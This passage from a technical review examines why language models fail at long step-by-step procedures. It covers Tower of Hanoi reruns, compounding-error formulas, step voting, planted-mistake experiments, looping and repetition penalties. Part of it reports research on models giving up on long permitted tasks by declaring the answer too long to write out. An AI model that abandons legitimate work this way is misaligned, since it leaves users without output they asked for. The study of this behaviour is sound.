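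They also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This worked less well and began to fail at 4 disks. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Reruns in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro collapsed there, although it was among the best models on River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" for any output without a complete, readable solution within the budget, so GPT-5 Pro may have either refused or produced a truncated list. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5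 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on Blocks World.

Igbinedion and colleagues tried to separate failures where a model gave up from those where it got the moves wrong. They gave six models puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used another model to search the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. They call this behaviour "context anxiety". The last column shows the share of each model's failures that they attribute to it.

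| Model | Solved, 7 disks | Solved, 8 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Failures attributed to giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 61% | 22% | 20% |

Two of the models that the Apple team had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often gave up, so the critics had a point. But Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gave up and still solved fewer puzzles than either of them, so a model that gives up might have failed anyway.

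These figures are approximate. Compared with the consensus of three human annotators, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the outputs without such a statement and missed 20% of those with one. The researchers report 30 puzzles per size, but some of their success rates, such as 98%, are not possible with 30 puzzles. They also state that every puzzle fitted within the models' output limits, but by their estimate of 25 tokens per move, Claude would have needed about 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, and its limit was 64,000.

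Their attempt to train away complaints about length is more informative. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. At 7 disks, complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. At 5 disks, complaints fell from 28% to 12%, and the model solved two more puzzles. At least for this model, most of the outputs that no longer mentioned length were still wrong.

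The critics were therefore right that the original scores mixed several kinds of failure, and that a score of zero above 12 disks is not evidence about ability, because the full list of moves does not fit within the output limit. But output length does not explain the failures at 8 to 10 disks, where the 2025 models often made wrong moves with most of that limit unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed even when it had to write only a few moves at a time. These are failures to carry out a long procedure without an error, and they do not establish a general limit on reasoning.

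## The arithmetic of errors over many steps

How reliable does a model have to be at each step to get through a procedure with hundreds of steps? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a formula from two simplifying assumptions. The model gets every step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened at the other steps, and it never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the length at which the success rate has dropped to $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

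$$p^t = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 95 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 38% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 91% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a benchmark of one-step questions, but it makes the 50% length about ten times longer. If $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, the chance of completing $t$ steps without error, $p^t$, is close to $e^{-\varepsilon t}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small and never above it, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves. A task long enough for one error on average therefore succeeds about 37% of the time.

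The formula also gives the accuracy needed for a given success rate. To solve the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi half the time, a model has to make 1,023 correct moves in a row, so its accuracy per move, $p$, must be $0.5^{1/1023} \approx 0.9993$, or one error in about 1,500 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant accuracy of 0.998, success would be 78% at 7 disks, 60% at 8, 36% at 9, 13% at 10 and 2% at 11. A graph of success against the number of disks would seem to show a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

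The reruns by Igbinedion and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 83% of the 7-disk puzzles. If we calculate $p$ from that figure, the formula predicts 69% at 8 disks and 22% at 10. The measured rates were 61% and 22%, a reasonable fit given about 30 puzzles per size.

### Adding skipped steps

A reasonable fit doesn't show why a model failed, though. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same calculation predicts 55% at 8 disks and 9% at 10, while the measured rates were 41% and 8%. The prediction at 10 disks is close even though the researchers attributed 73% of this model's failures to giving up.

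To include omissions, suppose that the model skips each step with probability $q$ and that every skip ruins the answer. If $p$ is now the accuracy of the steps that the model does carry out, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t(1-q)^t = [p(1-q)]^t$$

Only the product $p(1-q)$ affects the score. A model that miscalculates one step in 100 and never skips gets through 95 steps 38% of the time, and so does a model that skips one step in 100 and never miscalculates. Testing at more lengths doesn't separate the two, because both kinds of error lower the score in the same way as $t$ grows. Asking the model to write out every line might reduce $q$, while a calculator would improve $p$. The tester has to read the steps to find out which remedy is needed.

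Real omissions are less regular than this. The model that jumped from Chapter 10 to Chapter 40 left out 29 chapters at once, and a model that declines a long task may be reacting to the task's total length. A token limit doesn't fit the formula either, since every output that needs more tokens than the limit allows fails.

### Which way the assumptions bias the estimate

A tester can use the formula to predict success on a long task from a measured $p$, or to infer $p$ from a final score. Both go wrong if the assumptions fail:

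| What really happens | Real success compared with $p^t$ | Accuracy inferred from the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cluster in certain runs | Higher | Too high |
| Accuracy falls on longer tasks, and $p$ comes from short ones | Lower | Too low for short tasks |
| The model repairs some errors | Higher | Too high |
| Some errors don't affect the answer | Higher | Too high |

Clustering of errors can have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose that a model makes no errors in half of its runs and errs at 2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 0.99, for which the formula gives a 38% chance of completing 95 steps without an error. The actual success rate is 57%, because all of the error-free runs succeed and so do 15% of the others.

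Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *APIFlow-Bench*, where 19 models used tools to operate simulated web services in chains of up to 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks on their own. If errors were independent, it would pass $0.949^{20} \approx 35\%$ of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. The researchers offer two explanations, though they don't measure how much each contributes. A model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the rest, and the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that matter for it, so some mistakes don't affect the result.

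Other experiments show a deviation in the opposite direction. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave leading models repetitive tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one, or adding two long numbers. They fitted 19 curves of accuracy against length, and all 19 ruled out independent errors at a constant rate. Accuracy stayed high on short inputs and then fell faster than the formula predicts.

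One possible reason is that a longer task makes even its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that final scores can't settle this. If success falls steadily with length, some explanation in which the early steps are unaffected always fits the scores equally well. Zhao therefore compared the same steps inside a short and a long task. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B had to multiply a number by one given value, add another, and repeat this with new values. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the difference. A tester who measures $p$ on short tasks would therefore overestimate success on long ones. Accuracy can also fall as a run goes on, partly because a model's own mistakes make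 further mistakes more likely.

If a model corrects a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage, its effective accuracy per step rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.5$, accuracy rises to 0.995, and success over 95 steps rises from 38% to 62%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more detailed calculation, in which an error first contaminates a run and may later make it fail for good. With its illustrative numbers, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent recovers. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the model later corrects it, so the lengths they report understate how often a model that corrects itself would reach the right answer.

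Errors that don't affect the answer, such as the stray 22 in the six-number sum, have the same effect on the final score as repairs. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) use such errors to make a general objection to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the formula to single tokens and concluded that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. They argue that in ordinary prose only about 5% to 10% of tokens really matter for the whole, and most slips are harmless. They also suggest that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text.

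Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis and have not fitted it to data from one benchmark. It is plausible for essays but applies less well to execution traces. Most traces contain filler words that a model can vary freely, but each step also has a value that the next step needs. The number of important tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the original formula applies again, with $p$ as the accuracy per step.

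### Splitting the procedure and voting on every step

Since even a small error rate can make a task with many steps fail, one solution is to catch errors before the next step uses them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked for only one step per call, as in the skip-to-state method, and had several calls vote on each step. Splitting the task this way is not enough without the voting, because the task still needs $t$ correct steps in a row.

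Under their voting rule, the software keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose $k = 2$, $p = 0.99$ and, as the worst case, all wrong votes agree. The first two votes are both right with probability $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ and both wrong with probability $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Otherwise the votes are tied and the process starts again. The correct answer therefore wins with probability $0.9801 / (0.9801 + 0.0001) \approx 0.9999$. Voting reduces the error rate per step from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, usually with only two votes.

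The general rule follows from pairing up the possible races. In any race that the correct answer wins, there are some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w + k$ right ones, in a certain order. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse gives a race that the wrong answer wins. The first race has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$ and its mirror image $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$, so the first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. The same ratio must then hold between winning and losing overall, which gives

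$$P(\text{correct answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

For a task of 1,023 steps with $p = 0.99$, the results are:

| Lead required | Errors per step after voting | Success over 1,023 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.003% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 90% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 3.06 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps and a 95% chance of success, a lead of four would be enough at this accuracy. Voting on complete outputs is far less effective, because at 0.99 accuracy per step only about one in 29,000 would be entirely correct. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over whole answers to a long task, the length models could manage rose only slightly.

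Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model a description of the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Its error rate was around one in 1,000, so it would have made about 1,000 mistakes without voting. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, every move was correct.

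The software also discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format. The error rate rose to about one in ten once a response passed roughly 700 tokens, so the token limit, which would be a fault in an ordinary test, helped filter out errors here.

This filter helped mainly by removing errors that several calls shared. The formula treats votes as independent, and in a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full task, a few steps produced far more errors than average, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the correct answer to a step is less likely than a particular wrong one, extra votes make the result worse. At $p = 0.4$, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and 2% when a lead of ten is required.

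### When the same step keeps going wrong

Pushkin and Abbe (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. They gave the models the solution strategy and asked for one move and the resulting position in each call. This worked much better than asking for the whole solution at once, but with o4-mini it failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour, however many votes the researchers used.

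Most steps were almost always right, but from 12 checkers upwards, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually made the mistake when copying the position. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, the model wrote one too few. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, and errors were spread much more evenly across steps. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the checkers or the board positions, much as Zheng and colleagues numbered list items, but they haven't tested this.

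Splitting the task into separate calls makes such an error permanent. The next call receives only the faulty position, so the model can't restore the missing checker from an earlier line. Pushkin and Abbe call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

Their own method, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. If several one-step answers agree, the software accepts them. If they don't, it asks the model to write eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from one or two positions before it. Each trace counts as a vote on the disputed step, and the software discards any trace that contradicts the moves it has already accepted. Starting earlier can help. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier.

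With LEAD, o4-mini succeeded in 56% of attempts with 12 checkers of each colour and 84% with 13. Without the votes from earlier starting points, those rates fell to 4% and 0%. An attempt with 13 checkers took about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for one-step calls with voting and 0.5 million for one-step calls alone. LEAD still cannot undo a move once the software has accepted it, and it goes wrong if all the initial one-step answers contain the same mistake. For the largest puzzles, the researchers had to raise the number of initial answers to 70 to make this less likely.

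### Does the score belong to the model?

GPT-4.1 mini did not solve the 20-disk puzzle the way Shojaee and colleagues had asked models to solve theirs. It received the strategy, and ordinary software stored the position, counted the votes and decided which answers to ignore. The model supplied the individual moves, which it got right far more often than not. The million correct moves are therefore a result about the whole system, and only the accuracy per step describes the model with that prompt.

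The system's score is a poor measure of how good the model is. According to the formula, a model that makes one error in 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle with a required lead of three votes. A model that makes ten times as many errors has a 98.9% chance with a required lead of four. Allowing repeated attempts also hides differences between models. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, the share of tasks passed at least once in five attempts varied by no more than seven percentage points across the 19 models, but the share passed all five times varied by 44 points.

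Voting and splitting, like asking for a program instead of a list of moves, are good ways to test what people could achieve with a model, but not how long a procedure it can write out by itself. A tester who uses them should publish the accuracy per step, the required lead, the number of calls and the rule for discarding answers, because readers need these details to work out how much of the result came from the model.

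## Experiments on repetition, earlier mistakes and variable look-up

The formula $p^t$ assumes that a step is equally likely to succeed whatever text comes before it. Several groups have tested this by keeping a step the same and changing the text before it.

### Correct lines that lead to a wrong answer

Jojic and colleagues gave a code-tuned GPT-3 model the unfinished line "Because 2<1 is" and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token. They put between 1 and 15 correct lines above it, such as "Because 2<7 is true we ...", each comparing 2 with a random number from 3 to 9. They ran 20 trials with different random numbers.

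After only a few such lines, the model gave "false" a far higher probability than "true". After seven, the odds were about even, and with more than seven it usually gave "true" the higher probability. The odds of "true" rose more than a millionfold from the shortest context to the longest. Results varied widely with the random numbers, so seven lines is only a rough average.

In a bubble-sort trace, an almost sorted list produces a run of this kind because many comparisons are "true" before the first pair in the wrong order. Two lists of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty, and a tester who uses only short random lists may never see the problem. The experiment exaggerates the pattern, though, because every line starts with 2 and none contains "false", while a real trace is more mixed. It also covers only one model, which is older than GPT-4. Skip-to-state reduces the risk by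 deleting the older lines.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens when the earlier lines are wrong. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn and adds its value to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Each word determines the next step, so the model has nothing to plan.

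The models first had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy per step had been constant, it would have had to be below about 95.5% to produce that many failures. It started higher than that, so its accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

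A few errors were formatting errors. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the answer field. The researchers marked these answers wrong because they had forbidden any working, but a more lenient harness might have accepted them.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, a drop between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes, because the history is just as long. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They count a step as correct if the model adds the right value to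 its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

They found both effects. Larger models stayed more accurate as the task got longer, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these three showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of wrong sums.

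Without planted errors, it would be hard to show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, but neighbouring errors can have a common cause, such as a difficult input. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation by setting the error rate themselves.

A planted mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking and had it process and number a long series of records. Shortly after step 100, he raised the number in the model's last line by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but never corrected the error, so the numbering was still 10 too high about twenty steps later.

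Newer models also make inherited errors of this kind. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on long data-analysis sessions and attributed between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but built on an earlier wrong result.

### Does thinking protect a model?

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two possible reasons. Training reasoning models with rewards for correct answers may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh on each turn.

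The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier totals. To get the right total without them, a model has to add up all the values again, so the wrong totals may not have affected these models because they didn't use them. Adding everything up again is feasible for a short list of numbers, but in a long procedure, starting again at every step would soon use up the token limit.

Other remedies worked less well. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in ordinary Gemma 3 models. Telling models to check the previous total first helped Gemma 3 in early turns, but the checks filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes miscalculated during the check. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns did help. Skip-to-state can help for the same reason, which is that the next total depends only on the previous total, the dictionary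 and the new word.

Thinking does not fully protect a model when the context contains a whole faulty solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions along with the question and told them to check each before writing their own. They chose questions that strong open-weight models answered correctly only some of the time. The table shows the results for 13 AIME 2025 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

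| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy, and on the AIME 2024 problems one wrong solution made almost no difference to them. Telling the other models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where the solver has to make 24 from four numbers, the models' new attempts were also more similar to the wrong attempt than attempts made without it were.

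Qwen3 models therefore stayed accurate after a history full of wrong totals but not after a single wrong worked solution. Other models had written many of the wrong solutions, and the prompt required the model to examine them, whereas the Qwen3 models in the running-sum task could ignore the old totals. An execution trace is closer to the worked solution in this respect, because each step has to use the previous step's result.

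A long context can also make models less effective at checking their reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that models had written with a lot of extra text in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." When the researchers removed the extra text from the prompt, the models reviewed the same reasoning for longer and gave better answers.

### How many additions in one answer?

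In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With reasoning, the lists were far longer. The last column applies the length formula from the previous section to each result.

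| Model | Words added at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These error rates are rough, since each model had only 20 to 50 runs, and they exclude mistakes that a model corrected before giving its final sum. A model can also add numbers in any order, so it does not have to work through the list one step at a time. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which are harder to shorten in this way. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they improved substantially with it.

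Sinha and colleagues apply these results to the Tower of Hanoi dispute. They argue that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out, because they began with many correct moves. The running-sum task makes this explanation plausible, since models failed at execution there even when given the plan, but it does not rule out planning errors in the puzzle.

The counts date from 2025, and newer models would probably get further. A later benchmark, *LongCoT*, tests a related ability with 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can handle each step alone, but the full solutions take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. These problems also require the model to plan through many connected steps, so the scores don't measure how many words either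 model could add up.

### Reasoning models that loop

A model can also get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an output as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at low temperatures. Among the versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen, the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) looped in 76% of its outputs and the largest (32 billion) in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model that had supplied its training text, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop more than the teacher, so the researchers see imperfect learning as a main cause.

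They explain one way this can happen with a simple calculation. Suppose that in the training text the next action is a step forward 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell the right step forward from four wrong ones, the best it can do is to spread the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start keeps its 30% and is now the most probable action. At temperature 0, the software picks it every time. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the model confuses $n$ possible steps forward, it favours the easy action when

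$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Small transformers that the researchers trained on a path-finding task with these proportions did loop at low temperatures.

Loops can also start when several next steps are equally good. The model learns to give one of them a slightly higher probability, and because this bias is the same each time the choice comes up, it keeps picking that step. Once some text has repeated, the model gives further repetition a higher probability, much as the run of "true" lines made another "true" more likely.

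Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues regard a higher temperature as a stopgap. The prompt recipes, however, used temperature 0, which can cause loops in a small reasoning model. A harness that checks only the final answer would record these loops as ordinary failures.

These rates come from competition mathematics, and models may loop more or less often when executing an algorithm. The definition of a loop would also need adjusting, since it could count a correct but repetitive trace as one.

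### Penalties on repeated tokens

To prevent loops, some testers use a penalty that makes the software less likely to pick tokens the model has already written. It works on the logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas. A "repetition penalty" $\theta$, typically between 1.1 and 1.3, divides a used token's score by $\theta$ if the score is positive and multiplies it by $\theta$ if it is negative. It has the same effect whether the token has appeared once or a hundred times. The "frequency penalty" $\alpha$ grows with every use, and the "presence penalty" $\beta$ is a fixed deduction for any token already used:

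$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha \cdot \text{count}(v) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ already used}]$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$ before the penalty and $z'_v$ is its score afterwards. An equals sign can easily appear 50 times in an execution trace. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the penalty then lowers its score by 15, and its odds relative to an unused token fall by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. The model may still write it if nothing else fits, but the penalty keeps growing as the trace gets longer.

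The same penalty would have changed the "2<1" experiment. After seven lines with "true", it takes 2.1 points off "true" and nothing off "false", which turns even odds into about 8 to 1 for "false". "False" is correct here, but the penalty would favour it just as strongly if the next comparison were 2 < 8.

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, measured the effect of penalties for repeating tokens on two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, using AIME problems and the GPQA science questions. The frequency penalty did badly even at low values. In one output, with a penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of 0, the model repeated a token until its penalty grew too high, then switched to another token and repeated that one. At 0.9, both models scored close to zero on AIME. The researchers suspect that, over thousands of tokens of reasoning, the penalty grows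 too large on common tokens the model needs.

The repetition penalty worked better, but even at its best setting, up to about 4% of outputs at low temperatures still contained loops. Stronger penalties made repetition more common. With a penalty of 1.5, as many as 45.5% of R1-Distill-14B's answers to the science questions degenerated into repetition.

Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty based on Lempel-Ziv file compression. It finds series of tokens that repeat within the last 512 tokens and mainly penalises the token that would continue the match. This removed practically all loops without lowering scores. But they expect it to do worse when repetition is intended, such as when a model is asked to write the letter "a" 100 times. Execution traces are likely to have the same problem, because each line closely resembles the one before it. They did not test traces, so it is still unknown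 how much any of these penalties would reduce accuracy on them.

Some developers penalise repetition during training instead, with mixed results. *HAPO* (2025) lowered the reward for answers that repeated the same three tokens. Accuracy fell by about 5% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 and 9% on AIME 2024, perhaps because the penalty was too strong. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) tested training with and without a similar penalty. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B repeated text up to the token limit and averaged 13% on medical questions, compared with 56% with it. Qwen2.5 models did not need the penalty.

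Repetition penalties are also still used at test time. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) set a penalty of 1.3 for Google's Gemma models, as a known remedy for degenerate outputs. Anyone adapting such a set-up for long execution traces should first try it without the penalty, and report the value if the model needs one.

### Looking up a value or having it written out

Constant substitution is meant to spare the model a look-up. Sinha and colleagues did not test "i < 4" against "i < n", but they did separate look-up from addition in their running-sum task:

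| What the model gets in each turn | What it has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Look up its value | Nearly perfect |
| Two numbers | Add them | Nearly perfect |
| A number | Add it to the running total | Good, with a slow decline |
| A word | Look up its value and add it to the running total | Clearly worse |

The last two tasks differ only in whether the model receives a word or its value, and the model performed better when it received the value. Look-up barely affected performance by itself, but it hurt performance when the model also had to keep a total.

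The benefit for "i < 4" is probably much smaller. In the experiment, the model needed a different entry from a list of 100 at every turn, whereas in a loop it needs the same value of n each time. Once it has written "4" in its trace, it can copy the number from there. The slow decline in the third task also shows a limit of the method. A tester can write a constant into the prompt but not a running total, which changes at every step.

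For values that change, Serval's experiments suggest that a reminder close to the next step can help. Qwen3-8B numbered 8,000 records, in 20 runs of 400, without a single mistake. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs. He then ran shorter tests of 200 records with the irrelevant text and different additions after it:

| Added after the irrelevant text | Runs with a wrong number |
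|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 |
| The last correct number, before each record from the second on | 0 of 20 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 |

Giving the number only once, after the first mistake, was less reliable. Of 15 runs, eight returned to the correct numbering for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

The reminder came from software that knew the correct number, so in a test of execution it would do part of the task for the model. A model that writes out its own state at every step, as Jojic and colleagues recommend, also keeps the value nearby in the text, but if that value is wrong, the next step starts from it.

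Repeating the input can also make look-up easier. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gave models the same prompt twice in a row. On one list look-up task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. With reasoning switched off, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly reduced it in none.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved fewer long arithmetic problems when it copied more of the prompt into its reasoning. It solved 55% to 64% of them when less than 40% of its reasoning overlapped with the prompt. With more overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero. The copying may have caused the failures, or the model may have copied more when it was already stuck.

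Writing values out is therefore most likely to help when a model without a reasoning phase has to look something up in a long table at every step. For a single limit such as n, no experiment has measured a benefit, and writing the numbers in by hand can introduce mistakes.

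## Checking every step instead of the final answer

For five of their algorithms, Zheng and colleagues compared the states in each trace, in order, with those of a reference executor, instead of checking only the final answer. In bubble sort, for example, a state was the current list of numbers.

### Process accuracy

The comparison gave two scores. Intermediate accuracy is the share of traces in which every state is right. Process accuracy also gives credit for a partly correct trace. For $N$ traces, it is

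$$\text{Process accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{length of the correct prefix}_i}{\max(\text{states written}_i,\ \text{states required}_i)}$$

Suppose a procedure requires six states, and the model writes five, of which the first three are right. The score is the length of the correct prefix divided by the length of the longer trace, which gives 3/6 = 0.5. If the model had written ten states with the same correct prefix, the score would be 3/10 = 0.3. Dividing by the longer trace prevents a model from getting full marks if it stops early or runs on. States after the first error don't count, because later steps build on the wrong value.

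Most of the faulty outputs for the six-number sum in the first section look quite different under this measure:

| Output | Final answer | States written | Correct prefix | Process accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | Missing | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Steps replaced by "..." | Right | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Wrong sum carried forward | Wrong | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Right answer, wrong step | Right | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

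The truncated output now scores highest, and the two outputs that passed on their final answer score no better than the one that failed. But three different faults get the same score of 0.33. Process accuracy locates the first fault, but the tester still has to read that line to find out what went wrong.

GPT-4 scored 100% on all three measures for all five algorithms when it had the written instructions, but the older models did not. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct final answers, the percentage of traces with every state correct, and process accuracy, for ten inputs per algorithm.

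| Algorithm | GPT-3.5-Turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 60 / 60 / 71.7 | 70 / 70 / 81.4 |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt (text search) | 30 / 80 / 86.7 | 10 / 50 / 66.7 |
| Task scheduling | 40 / 40 / 71.0 | 50 / 50 / 50.0 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 0 / 0 / 43.2 | 10 / 0 / 4.4 |
| Breadth-first search | 10 / 0 / 18.7 | 0 / 0 / 0.0 |

On task scheduling, text-davinci-003 got more right answers than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its failed traces were worse. Its five perfect traces account for its whole score of 50.0, so the five failed ones were wrong from the first state. GPT-3.5-Turbo's six failed traces were right for about half their length on average. A tester who saw only the final answers would miss this difference.

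The text-search row shows that the check can miss errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo got every checked state right in eight traces but gave only three right answers. Zheng and colleagues checked only the table that this algorithm builds before it starts searching, so errors in the search went unnoticed.

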